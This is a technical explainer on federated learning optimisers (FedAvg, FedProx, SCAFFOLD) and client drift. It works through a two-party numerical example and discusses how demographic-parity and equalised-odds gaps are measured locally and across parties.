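# Federated optimisers for client drift (FedProx, SCAFFOLD, FedNova, FedOpt, Mime) and their effect on group fairness

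## Federated averaging, client drift and the measurement of group fairness

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties, such as hospitals, state agencies, firms or individual phones, hold and do not share. A central server sends the current model to the parties, each party trains it further on its own records, and the server combines the results into a new version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with the photographs and typed text on mobile phones in mind. In *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, Boutros (2026) notes that the total number of patients may be large while their records are spread across health systems that cannot easily merge them. Boutros lists the risk of unexpected imbalances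 in the model's accuracy among the technique's drawbacks.

At the start of each training round, the server sends out the global model, a long list of numerical parameters. Each party then takes one or more local steps. In each step, it computes the gradient of the loss on its own records (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. It then sends its altered parameters back to the server, which averages them with those of the other parties. The records stay where they are, but the updates can still leak information about them. McMahan and colleagues point out that for some simple text models, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words a user typed.

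Participation in a round depends on whether the parties are institutions or devices. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish "cross-silo" training, typically among 2 to 100 institutions that are almost always reachable, from "cross-device" training, which may span up to ten billion phones or sensors. Cross-silo training can have full participation, where every party joins every round. Cross-device training has only partial participation. A typical round uses 50 to 5,000 devices, 5% or more of those drop out, and any one device will probably contribute only once to a given model. Methods that require each party to store information from its previous round therefore suit institutions better than devices. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) stresses that the server also doesn't fully control which devices it samples.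 Phones train while they charge, and speakers of American and British English charge theirs at different hours, so a round can easily over-represent one group of users.

### FedAvg

Suppose party k holds n_k of the n records in total, and let F_k(w) be the average loss of a model with parameters w on that party's records. The aim is to minimise

f(w) = Σ_k (n_k / n) · F_k(w).

This is the average loss over all the records, just as if they sat in one place, and the model that minimises it is the pooled optimum. Federated averaging, or FedAvg, approaches the pooled optimum in two moves. Every participating party starts from the global model w_t and repeats the local step

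w^k ← w^k − η · ∇F_k(w^k),

where η is the step size and the party usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of records. The server then takes the average of the local models, weighted by data size:

w_{t+1} = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w^k.

The number of local steps follows from the batch size and the number of passes over the data. A party with 600 images that makes five passes in batches of ten takes 300 local steps per round.

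If every party takes a single step using all its data, FedAvg is ordinary gradient descent on the pooled loss, because the average of the parties' gradients is the gradient of their average loss. Parties take more steps to get as much work as possible out of each round, because communication is the main constraint. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at one megabyte per second or less and to join only a few rounds a day, and they expected the burden of computation on the phone to be negligible by comparison.

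In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, more local training could greatly reduce the number of rounds needed, but the reduction depended on the data. They trained a small image network to 99% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the images spread over 100 parties. When they dealt the images out at random, training took 626 rounds with one local step and 20 rounds with 300. When they sorted the images first, so that most parties saw only two different digits, the same change cut the number of rounds from 483 to 229, and training with five local steps took 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as with one. Uneven data does not always shrink the benefit. On a task of predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a party, FedAvg cut the number of rounds from 3,906 to 41, a larger reduction than on a shuffled version of the same text. McMahan and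 colleagues attributed this to a few roles with very many lines. On that task, though, very long local training made progress stall or the model diverge.

FedAvg remains the baseline for nearly all later methods. Patel (2025), in *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, calls it arguably the most popular optimisation algorithm in the field. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), a review with an emphasis on systems running on phones, lists FedAvg and its variants among the most popular algorithms in deployment.

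### Client drift in a two-party example

Heterogeneity means differences between the parties in data distribution, data quantity or computing speed. When the data differ, every local step after the first starts from a point that only one party has reached and follows a gradient computed only from that party's records. Each local model moves towards its own optimum, which shifts the average too. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2020), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this client drift and prove that it persists even when all parties take part in every round and compute exact gradients on all their data, so noise and sampling are not the cause.

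Two parties and a model with a single parameter w are enough to show the mechanism. Each party has a loss of the form a(w − b)²/2, where b is the party's own optimum and a is the curvature, which sets how sharply the loss rises on either side. Party 1 has a = 1 and b = 0. Party 2 has a = 4 and b = 10. They carry equal weight, so the pooled loss is the average of the two, and its slope is zero where

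1 · (w − 0) + 4 · (w − 10) = 0, which gives w = 8.

The pooled optimum lies closer to Party 2's because a given error costs Party 2 more.

If a round of FedAvg starts at this point with step size 0.1, Party 1's gradient is 8 and Party 2's is −8. The first local steps take them to 7.2 and 8.8, and cancel in the average. The gradients at these new positions are 7.2 and −4.8. Party 2's gradient has shrunk more because its curve is steeper and it has already covered much of the distance to its own optimum. The second steps therefore don't cancel, and they move the average from 8 to 7.88.

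The point at which this slippage stops has a simple formula. One local step multiplies a party's distance from its own optimum by (1 − ηa), so K steps multiply it by (1 − ηa)^K. Write c for the fraction of the distance that the party covers in a round:

c = 1 − (1 − ηa)^K.

A party that starts at w ends the round at w + c(b − w), and the server's average is

w + ½ c₁(b₁ − w) + ½ c₂(b₂ − w).

A fixed point is a model that another round leaves unchanged. Here that means the last two terms sum to zero, so

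w* = (c₁b₁ + c₂b₂) / (c₁ + c₂).

With one local step, c equals ηa, so the curvatures act as the weights and the formula gives the pooled optimum. As K grows, both fractions approach 1, so the curvatures have less effect on the weights and the fixed point approaches the plain average of the two parties' optima.

| Local steps K | c₁ (Party 1) | c₂ (Party 2) | Fixed point | Pooled loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
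| 1 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 8.00 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.640 | 7.71 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.994 | 6.04 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 5.01 | 31.2 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 31.3 |

*The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (Patel, Glasgow and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version for quadratic losses with any number of parties and parameters, where matrices replace the fractions c. *FedSplit* (Pathak and Wainwright, 2020) shows that, for convex losses, a fixed point of FedAvg with several local steps is a model from which the gradients along all the parties' local paths sum to zero. The pooled optimum requires only that the gradients at the shared starting point sum to zero, and the two conditions generally give different models.

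Local steps still speed up early training. Starting from w = 0, FedAvg with ten local steps reaches 4.97, 5.85 and 6.01 in its first three rounds. With one local step it reaches 2.00, 3.50 and 4.63, and it overtakes the ten-step version only in the fifth round. If training is limited to three rounds, ten local steps are the better choice, even though that version converges to the wrong answer.

A smaller step size reduces the error. With η = 0.01 and ten local steps, the fixed point of the example is 7.78. For quadratic losses, *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021) shows that the distance from the pooled optimum is at most of the order of η(K − 1), so gradually lowering the step size during training can remove it. A constant step size cannot. *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) constructs a linear regression on which FedAvg with several passes per round settles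 at a sub-optimal point even when the constant step size is small. Smaller steps also require more communication rounds, which local training was meant to reduce. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that on some problems FedAvg's error after R rounds cannot fall faster than in proportion to 1/R², even with exact gradients and full participation.

In this example, heterogeneity moves FedAvg's fixed point away from the pooled optimum only if the two parties differ in both their optima and their curvature. If they had the same optimum, FedAvg would find it whatever the number of local steps, although Pathak and Wainwright observe that such parties would have little reason to train together. If they had different optima but equal curvature, c₁ would equal c₂ and the fixed point would be the plain average of the optima, which would also be the pooled optimum.

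Real networks have no such simple formula, and drift is not the only problem heterogeneity causes. Even at w = 8 the pooled loss is 20, because no single value of w suits both parties. Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Federated Optimization Fails to Achieve Perfect Fitting?* that this distance between the parties' optima explains falling accuracy better than drift does. They ran 13 federated methods on an image task, including several designed to correct drift, and every one did worse as the data became more heterogeneous. With a large language model on a set of language-understanding tasks, accuracy fell from 82.9% under the most even division of the data to 60.5% under the least even. Their explanation seems incomplete. Dividing the same records differently changes each party's own optimum but not the pooled loss, as long as parties are weighted in proportion to their data.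 A model trained on the pooled records would have lost no accuracy, so something in the federated training must account for much of the fall.

### Gaps between groups, on one party's data and on everyone's

A loss is an average over people and does not reveal which of them bear the errors. Measures of group fairness compare how a model treats groups that share a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. Take a lender's model that approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and suppose it later becomes known who would have repaid:

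| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, among those who would repay | 45 of 60 (75%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Approved, among all | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

The demographic parity gap, or DP gap, is the largest difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions. Here it is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The equalised odds gap, or EO gap, makes the same comparison among people with the same true outcome and takes the largest difference it finds. The model approves repaying men more often than repaying women by 0.15, and defaulting men more often than defaulting women by 0.025, so the EO gap is 0.15. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, write the two measures, for a model θ and a data distribution D, as

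DP gap(θ, D) = max over groups g, g′ of |P(favourable | g) − P(favourable | g′)|

EO gap(θ, D) = max over g, g′ and outcomes y of |P(favourable | g, y) − P(favourable | g′, y)|.

Both measures range from 0 to 1, where 0 means equal treatment as that measure defines it. With more than two groups, the value is the largest difference between any two of them.

The two measures can disagree. A perfectly accurate lender would approve the 60 men and 40 women who repay, giving an EO gap of zero and a DP gap of 0.20. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* partly because demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their true outcomes. A lender who picks creditworthy men but picks women at random can also satisfy demographic parity, as long as the approval percentages match. Equalised odds is calculated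 from recorded outcomes, so any errors or biases in those records affect it too.

In federated learning, the size of a fairness gap depends on whose data is used to measure it. A local gap is a DP or EO gap measured on one party's data, and a pooled gap is measured on all parties' data combined. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two university departments as the parties. Department A accepts 20% of its applicants, women and men alike, and Department B accepts 80% of both, so each has a local DP gap of zero. But 90 of the 100 women apply to A and 90 of the 100 men apply to B, so overall 26% of the women and 74% of the men are accepted, a pooled gap of 0.48. Local gaps can also cancel out when the data is pooled. If one hospital refers 70% of men and 30% of women for a treatment, and an equally large one does the opposite, both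 have a local gap of 0.40 and the pooled gap is zero.

Wang and colleagues prove that the pooled gap can be arbitrarily large even when every local gap is zero, and vice versa. The pooled gap is also not a fixed weighted average of the local gaps, so it cannot be calculated from a table of their averages. The relationship between the two depends on how evenly the groups are spread across the parties. For the DP gap, the pooled value cannot exceed the largest local value plus a coefficient that measures how far the ratio of women to men at any party departs from the overall ratio. In the admissions example this coefficient is 8, so the bound is uninformative, because the DP gap can never exceed 1. When the parties' data follow the same distribution, local and pooled gaps coincide, as *FairFed* (2021) notes.

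Which gap matters depends on the decision at stake. A regulator looking at a national lending market may want the pooled gap, which can be calculated without sharing records if each party reports how many people it has in each group and how many of them the model approves. Chang and Shokri measure the gap locally, reasoning that people encounter the model at a particular party, so the local distribution is the one relevant to them. According to *LoGoFair* (2025), methods that reduce the pooled gap cannot specifically address local gaps. Local gaps are also harder to estimate. If a hospital has 20 women in its test data and their true approval rate is 30%, the standard error of its estimate is about ten percentage points. Picking the largest difference among several small groups also tends to exaggerate the gap.

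In this field, "fairness" often refers to a different property, evenness across parties, which is the degree to which a model's accuracy is similar from one party to another. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2026), a survey, lists it separately from group fairness, and Chang and Shokri found that most earlier work on fairness in federated learning concerned parties and not demographic groups. Two banks may both get 80% accuracy from a shared model that approves 90% of repaying men and 70% of repaying women at each bank. Accuracy is then even across the banks, but the EO gap is at least 0.20 at both. Conversely, one bank may get 90% accuracy and the other 70%, with the errors falling equally on men and women at each.

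Reaching the pooled optimum does not guarantee similar losses across parties either. In the two-party example, the pooled optimum is w = 8, where the loss is 32 for Party 1 and 8 for Party 2. FedAvg with ten local steps converges to w = 6.04, where the losses are 18.2 and 31.3. These are higher on average but closer together.

### Two yardsticks

A fairness gap of 0.16 at one hospital is hard to interpret without knowing what gap other models would have produced there. Chang and Shokri therefore compare the federated model with two others. The standalone model is trained only on the party's own data. A party's fairness benefit from federated learning is the standalone model's local gap minus the federated model's local gap, so a negative benefit means that joining widened the gap. The centralised model is trained on the pooled data of all parties and serves as a reference for what collaboration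 could have achieved if nobody had needed to keep data private.

Suppose the hospital's standalone model has a gap of 0.10, the centralised model a gap of 0.12 and the federated model a gap of 0.16. The benefit of joining is −0.06, meaning that the gap widens by 0.06. Pooling the data accounts for 0.02 of this increase. The other 0.04 must come from how the models were trained, because the centralised and federated models learned from the same records. Client drift could be the cause, but so could differences in tuning or training time, or chance.

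Real deployments usually have no centralised model to compare against, because parties that could pool their data would not need federated learning. In *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues trained one model across Danish and Norwegian patient registries and compared it with each country's standalone model. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived. On Norwegian patients, the federated model scored 0.791 and Norway's own model 0.802. On Danish patients, the federated model scored 0.805 and the Norwegian model 0.784. The intervals around the two scores on Norwegian patients overlap widely, so joining may not have worsened predictions for them. Without a centralised model, however, we cannot tell whether a better algorithm could have scored higher.

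FedProx, SCAFFOLD, FedNova, FedOpt and Mime, all from 2018 to 2020, were designed to train better than FedAvg on heterogeneous data. None of their objectives includes a term for demographic groups, but they may still reduce the gaps between groups. Chang and Shokri found that federated training can widen local gaps beyond those of the centralised model, and if drift causes the excess, a method that removes drift should also remove the excess. However, the pooled optimum is only the best model on average. It may itself treat groups unequally, and getting closer to it can leave a particular party worse off, as the move from 6.04 to 8 does to Party 1. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the gaps between groups shrink when a method brings the model closer to the pooled optimum.

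## FedProx (2018): a penalty for moving far from the global model

FedProx is the earliest of the five methods and changes FedAvg the least. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, designed it to handle both client drift and slow devices. Phones with weak processors, low batteries or poor connections may not finish their local training before the server closes the round. Servers usually discarded the work of these slow phones, known as stragglers, which also skews the training data if slow phones hold different data from fast ones. Averaging the unfinished models can also hurt convergence, because the phones then differ in how far they have trained as well as in their data.

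### Partial work and the proximal term

In FedProx, the server averages whatever each party has managed by the deadline. In place of its own loss F_k(w), each party minimises

h_k(w; w_t) = F_k(w) + (μ/2) · ‖w − w_t‖².

Here w_t is the global model at the start of the round and ‖w − w_t‖² is the squared distance from it, summed over all parameters. The constant μ, the same for every party, sets the strength of this penalty, which Li and colleagues call the proximal term. The local step becomes

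w ← w − η · (∇F_k(w) + μ(w − w_t)),

so each step also pulls the model back by a fraction ημ of the distance it has moved. At the start of a round that distance is zero, and the first local step is the same as in FedAvg. With μ = 0 and no stragglers, the whole algorithm is FedAvg. Parties store nothing between rounds and send nothing extra, which suits cross-device training.

To describe unfinished work, Li and colleagues compare the slope of the local objective where a party stops with the slope where it started. A result is γ-inexact if

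‖∇h_k(w; w_t)‖ ≤ γ · ‖∇h_k(w_t; w_t)‖.

A γ of 0 means that the party found the exact minimum, and a γ of 1 allows for a party that did no work. In the two-party example, Party 2 has curvature 4 and optimum 10. If it starts from w_t = 8 with μ = 1 and step size 0.1, the slope of its penalised loss is −8 at the start, −4 after one step (at 8.8) and −2 after two (at 9.2). The exact minimum is at 9.6. If the deadline falls after two steps, γ is 2/8 = 0.25. The value can differ between parties and from round to round.

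### What the convergence theorem promises

The proof needs a limit on how much the parties disagree. Li and colleagues measure disagreement by comparing the size of the parties' gradients with the size of their average:

B(w)² = Σ_k (n_k / n) · ‖∇F_k(w)‖² / ‖∇f(w)‖².

If all parties have the same loss, B is 1. In the two-party example, B is 1.4 at w = 0, 3.9 at w = 7 and 33 at w = 7.9. B has no finite value at the pooled optimum, where the gradients of 8 and −8 cancel. The theorem therefore assumes a bound on B only where the squared length of the pooled gradient exceeds a chosen tolerance ε.

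Suppose this assumption holds and no loss, convex or not, curves more sharply than a limit L. Then one round lowers the pooled loss by at least ρ‖∇f(w_t)‖², on average over the random choice of parties. Here ρ depends on μ, γ, B, L and the number m of parties in the round, and it can be positive only if γB < 1 and B < √m. So the more the parties disagree, the more precisely each must solve its local problem and the more of them must take part. If the starting loss exceeds the minimum by Δ, it takes on the order of Δ/(ρε) rounds to bring the average squared gradient down to ε.

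For convex losses with exact local solutions, the theorem suggests μ ≈ 6LB², provided B is well above 1 and at most half of √m, where m is the number of parties per round. Since B grows near the optimum, a more accurate answer requires a larger penalty and more rounds. With L = 4 and B = 3.9, the penalty is about 370 and each round needs at least 62 parties. The experiments used ten parties per round and no penalty above 1, so the formula offers little guidance for them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also doesn't show that FedProx is faster than gradient descent without extra local steps.

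### The original experiments

Li and colleagues compared FedProx with FedAvg on five tasks:

- artificial data spread over 30 parties
- MNIST digits spread over 1,000 parties, each with only two digits
- handwritten letters spread over 200 parties, each with five of ten letters
- the Shakespeare next-character task, with 143 parties
- the sentiment of tweets, with 772 accounts as parties

In each round, ten parties each made up to 20 passes over their data. To imitate slow phones, Li and colleagues made 0%, 50% or 90% of them stop after a random number of passes. FedAvg discarded the work of the parties that stopped early, while FedProx kept it.

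With 90% stragglers, FedProx improved test accuracy over FedAvg by 22 percentage points on average. That figure combines the gain from accepting partial work with the gain from the penalty. The baseline was also very weak, because FedAvg dropped nine of the ten parties and its average was a single party's model, which on MNIST was trained that round on two digits.

Other comparisons change one thing at a time. FedProx with μ = 0 has no penalty but still accepts partial work from stragglers, which FedAvg drops. When there were stragglers, it converged faster and more stably than FedAvg, even when parties made at most one pass over their data. Accepting partial work made little difference on artificial data with the same distribution at every party, presumably because the remaining parties' data could stand in for the data FedAvg dropped.

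Without stragglers, FedProx differs from FedAvg only in the penalty. A well-chosen μ made training more stable, made some diverging runs converge and raised accuracy in most cases, but it could slow training on identically distributed data. Li and colleagues plot these comparisons but give no average gain for either change alone, so we cannot tell how many of the 22 points came from the penalty.

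The tuning may have favoured the penalty. For each dataset, Li and colleagues chose the step size for FedAvg with one local pass and no stragglers, then used it in every experiment. That step size may have been too large for 20 passes, and a smaller one might have steadied FedAvg as well as the penalty did.

### FedProx in the two-party example

Suppose both parties have time to minimise their local objectives exactly. A party with curvature a and optimum b starts from the global model w and looks for the v that minimises a(v − b)²/2 + μ(v − w)²/2. The slope is zero where

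a(v − b) + μ(v − w) = 0, which gives v = w + [a / (a + μ)] · (b − w).

The party therefore covers a fraction c = a/(a + μ) of the distance to its own optimum. The fixed-point formula for FedAvg, w* = (c₁b₁ + c₂b₂)/(c₁ + c₂), still applies. With curvatures 1 and 4 and optima 0 and 10, it becomes

w* = 40(1 + μ) / (8 + 5μ) = 8 − 24 / (8 + 5μ).

The shortfall, 24/(8 + 5μ), shrinks as μ grows but never reaches zero. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to w* by 1 − (c₁ + c₂)/2, listed below as the "factor per round".

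| μ | c₁ | c₂ | Fixed point | Loss of Party 1 | Loss of Party 2 | Factor per round | Rounds to cover 99% of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (FedAvg) | 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 6.15 | 18.9 | 29.6 | 0.35 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.286 | 7.59 | 28.8 | 11.7 | 0.81 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 7.95 | 31.6 | 8.4 | 0.98 | 189 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 | 8.00 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 1 | never |

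The penalty limits how far a party moves but does not correct its direction. If a round starts at the pooled optimum with μ = 1, Party 1 still moves towards 0 and reaches 4, Party 2 moves towards 10 and reaches 9.6, and the average falls from 8 to 6.8. When μ is very large, a/(a + μ) is close to a/μ, so each party effectively takes one short gradient step and the curvatures regain their proper weights. FedProx therefore approaches the pooled optimum by giving up most of the local progress meant to save communication. A larger penalty also shifts the burden from Party 2 to Party 1.

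FedAvg can reach the same points as FedProx if it does less local training. With two local steps of size 0.1, it settles at 7.71, the same point as FedProx with μ = 15. FedAvg gets there faster, because each round leaves 0.59 of the remaining distance, compared with 0.86 for FedProx. The server could make FedProx about as fast by multiplying its average change by about three, but in this example the penalty would still have no advantage over taking fewer local steps.

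Pathak and Wainwright prove that FedProx generally misses the pooled optimum unless all the parties share an optimum. This is compatible with the convergence theorem, which guarantees only a gradient below ε and requires a larger μ as ε falls. Charles and Konečný (2021) show in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* that methods such as FedAvg and FedProx trade accuracy for speed. For quadratic losses, a round is equivalent to a gradient step on a substitute loss that is easier to minimise but has its minimum at a different point. With μ = 1, losses with curvatures 1 and 4 are replaced by substitutes with curvatures 0.5 and 0.8.

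A model can miss the pooled optimum and still be accurate. Su, Xu and Yang (2021), in *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx*, simulated a linear regression with 25 parties and 500 records each. FedProx never reached the pooled optimum, yet it estimated the true coefficients almost as accurately as gradient descent with one local step. The parties' data all followed the same true relationship, and the pooled optimum is only an estimate of that relationship from noisy records. Su and colleagues also prove that if the relationship differs between parties, the model approaches a compromise and some error remains. The two-party example is closer to this case.

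### Choosing the penalty

Li and colleagues tried values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for the penalty weight μ. The best was 1 on three of the five tasks, and 0.01 and 0.001 on the other two. They also suggested adjusting μ during training, raising it by 0.1 whenever the loss rises and lowering it by 0.1 after the loss falls for five consecutive rounds. This worked well on their artificial data.

Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, gives the exact worst-case error for a given penalty. If every party's curvature lies between ℓ and L, the distance from FedProx's fixed point to the pooled optimum is at most

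ζ · (L − ℓ) / (2√(ℓL(ℓ + μ)(L + μ))),

where ζ is the root-mean-square size of the parties' gradients at the pooled optimum. In the two-party example ζ is 8, and the bound is 3.00, 1.90 and 0.48 for penalties of 0, 1 and 10. The actual errors are 3.00, 1.85 and 0.41. The result assumes full participation and strongly convex losses, which rules out neural networks. To use it for choosing μ, the parties would also need to know ζ, which depends on the optimum they are still looking for. Wang proves, for quadratic losses, that ordinary local gradient descent with small enough steps achieves the same worst-case trade-off between error and conditioning, the property that governs how fast a method can converge.

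*Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (2026), which concerns insurance for renewable-energy producers, gives a simpler rule, in which the penalty needed for stable convergence grows in proportion to the largest curvature among the parties. It also calls the penalty "exactly the correction needed" for the imbalance between producers. That is too strong, because setting μ to 4, the larger curvature in the two-party example, still leaves the model at 7.14.

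In practice, the best penalty varies by several orders of magnitude:

- *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) found that values around 0.00001 worked best for every number of parties it tried. With a step size of 0.1, such a penalty undoes a millionth of the party's movement at each step, so the method is practically FedAvg.
- *HeteRo-Select* (2025) deliberately chooses parties whose gradients disagree, and needed μ = 0.1 to benefit from this. A penalty of 0.01 left too much drift, and 0.5 suppressed learning.
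- Asad, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction*, measured 84.58% accuracy without a penalty, 85.00% with μ = 0.05 and 81.25% with μ = 0.5. The gain of 0.42 points is smaller than the variation between runs, and the four "hospitals" were overlapping samples of about 300 patients from one clinic.

Even a tuned penalty can give unreliable gains. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), a penalty weight (μ) of 0.1 reduced the average error in predicting an engine's remaining life from 17.95 to 17.07. This closed about 21% of the gap between standalone and centralised models, but the share ranged from about 6% to 30% depending on the random seed. On one seed, μ = 0.001 gave the best fault detection for one set of engines, while μ = 0.1 was better for predicting remaining life.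 A penalty tuned for average accuracy may likewise be a poor choice for narrowing gaps between demographic groups.

Jiang, Rodomanov and Stich (2024), in *Stabilized Proximal-Point Methods for Federated Optimization*, point out that FedProx needs a large penalty to converge accurately, which slows it down. Their method adds a term that replaces a party's own gradient at the start of the round with the average gradient of the participating parties. With full participation, parties that start at the pooled optimum stay there. The penalty only needs to be twice a measure of how much the parties' curvatures differ, so in the two-party example a penalty of 3 is enough. FedProx with μ = 3 settles at 6.96, whereas the corrected method has its fixed point at 8. The server can find a suitable penalty by trial, doubling it when a round fails a test and halving it when the round passes.

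The correction requires an extra exchange of gradients in each round, and it works less well when few parties take part. Li and colleagues had tried a similar correction with 10 of 30 parties per round, and it converged poorly on heterogeneous data. They attributed this to inaccurate estimates of the average gradient.

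## SCAFFOLD (2019): correcting the direction of each local step

FedProx limits how far each party's model moves during local training, but the model still moves towards that party's own optimum. SCAFFOLD ("stochastic controlled averaging"), which Karimireddy and colleagues first circulated in 2019, changes the direction of movement. At every local step, a party adjusts its gradient by subtracting an estimate of its own usual gradient and adding an estimate of the average gradient across all parties.

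### The algorithm, line by line

SCAFFOLD stores these estimates as control variates. Party k keeps c_k, an estimate of the gradient of its own loss, and the server keeps c, the average of c_k over all N parties. (In the FedAvg and FedProx formulas, c was a fraction of a distance. Here it is a gradient, with one number per model parameter.) All control variates can start at zero, and the parties carry equal weight. A round then runs as follows:

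1. The server picks the round's parties and sends them the global model w and its control variate c.
2. Each party copies w into a local model y and takes K local steps of the form y ← y − η · (∇F_k(y) − c_k + c).
3. The party computes a new control variate. Option I is c_k⁺ = ∇F_k(w). Option II is c_k⁺ = c_k − c + (w − y)/(Kη).
4. The party sends back the change in its model, y − w, and the change in its control variate, c_k⁺ − c_k.
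5. The server adds the average model change, multiplied by a server step size, to w. It adds the sum of the control variate changes, divided by N, to c.

Option I takes an extra pass over the party's data to compute the gradient at the global model. Option II reuses gradients the party has already computed. The total movement w − y is η times the sum of the K corrected gradients, so dividing it by Kη gives their mean. Adding c_k − c then removes the correction, which leaves the mean of the party's own gradients over the round. Karimireddy and colleagues found that Option I can be more stable, but they used Option II, which needs less computation, in all their experiments.

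In the last step, the server divides by N rather than by the number of participants, because c must remain the average over all parties, including those that did not take part in the round. If every control variate stayed at zero, the algorithm would be FedAvg.

Ideally, each local step would use the average of all parties' gradients at the party's current point y, but that would require contacting every party at every step, so SCAFFOLD approximates the average. If the party's gradient has changed little since the last round, ∇F_k(y) − c_k is close to zero and the party moves in the direction of c. The error depends on how well c_k matches the party's current gradient, not on how much the parties differ.

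### Why 8 is now a fixed point

In the two-party example, with optima at 0 and 10, the parties' gradients at the pooled optimum of 8 are 8 and −8. Once the control variates equal these values, c and both parties' corrected gradients are zero, so neither party moves, however many local steps it takes.

No model other than w = 8 is a fixed point. When nothing changes from round to round, each c_k equals the mean of that party's gradients, so the mean corrected gradient is c for both parties. Both therefore move by −Kηc, and their average stays the same only if c is zero. Each party then ends the round where it began. With these losses and a step size of 0.1, a party can return to its starting point only if its corrected gradient was zero from the start. The parties' gradients at w therefore equal their control variates, which average to zero, so w is 8.

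With w = 0 at the start and ten local steps of size 0.1, the first round is the same as in FedAvg. Party 1 stays at its optimum, 0, Party 2 moves to 9.94, and the average is 4.97. The control variates become c₁ = 0, c₂ = −9.94 and c = −4.97. In the second round of FedAvg, Party 1 would move from 4.97 back to 1.73. In SCAFFOLD, Party 1's gradient of 4.97 and the correction of −4.97 cancel, so it stays at 4.97 while Party 2 moves to 8.73.

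| Round | FedAvg, 1 local step | FedAvg, 10 local steps | SCAFFOLD, 10 local steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 4.97 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 5.85 | 6.85 |
| 3 | 4.63 | 6.01 | 7.57 |
| 4 | 5.47 | 6.04 | 7.84 |
| 5 | 6.10 | 6.04 | 7.94 |

SCAFFOLD covers 99% of the distance to 8 in five rounds, whereas FedAvg with one local step needs 17. Too many local steps can slow SCAFFOLD down, and with 50 per round it needs 29 rounds. In such a long round, each party settles where its corrected gradient is zero, so most of the gradients it averages only repeat the old correction.

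### The link to variance reduction

Control variates come from Monte Carlo sampling. To estimate the average of a quantity X from a few samples, a statistician can subtract a related quantity Y from X in each sample, then add back Y's known average. The result has the same average as X but varies less from sample to sample.

SAGA, a 2014 method for training on a single computer, applies this to gradients. A gradient computed from one random record is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all records. SAGA stores the latest gradient for each record. At each step, it takes the new gradient for a record, subtracts the stored one, and adds the average of all stored gradients. As the model settles, the new and stored gradients become nearly equal and the noise disappears. SCAFFOLD treats parties the way SAGA treats records. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the two methods coincide when one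 party per round takes a single exact step with Option I. *Beyond Scaffold* (2025) links SCAFFOLD to gradient tracking, in which each machine in a network maintains an estimate of the average gradient.

The correction therefore also reduces the noise from choosing different parties in each round. Suppose the two-party model has reached 8 and only one party joins the next round. FedAvg with ten local steps would move the model to 2.79 if Party 1 joins and to 9.99 if Party 2 joins. SCAFFOLD with correct control variates would keep it at 8 in either case. The noise from using small batches of a party's own records remains.

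### The lower bound for FedAvg and SCAFFOLD's rate

The 1/R² limit on how fast FedAvg's error can fall comes from two losses that Karimireddy and colleagues constructed:

F₁(w) = μw² + Gw and F₂(w) = −Gw.

Their average is μw²/2, with its minimum at 0. Suppose both parties start there and take two local steps. Party 2's gradient is −G everywhere, so it moves up by 2ηG. Party 1's gradient is G at first but shrinks to G(1 − 2μη) for the second step, so it moves down by slightly less, and the averaged model ends up at μη²G. Over many rounds, FedAvg settles at about ηG/2.

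A smaller step size brings this point closer to 0 but slows the approach. To get there from a distant start in R rounds, η must be at least of order 1/(μR). The remaining distance is then of order G/(μR), and the excess loss, which grows with the square of the distance, is of order G²/(μR²). The theorem holds for any number of local steps above one and for step sizes that change from round to round, but it assumes a server step size of 1. With a very large server step size and tiny local steps, FedAvg becomes ordinary gradient descent, which has no drift but gains nothing from local training.

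For losses with curvature between μ > 0 and L, SCAFFOLD reaches an error of ε in a number of rounds of the order of

σ²/(μKSε) + L/μ + N/S,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the variance of the noise in a party's gradients and S is the number of parties per round. No term measures how much the parties differ. With exact gradients the first term is zero and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. To cut the error to a hundredth, SCAFFOLD then needs a fixed number of extra rounds, whereas FedAvg, on the losses above, needs about ten times as many rounds in total. The last term, N/S, is roughly the time it takes for every party to join once.

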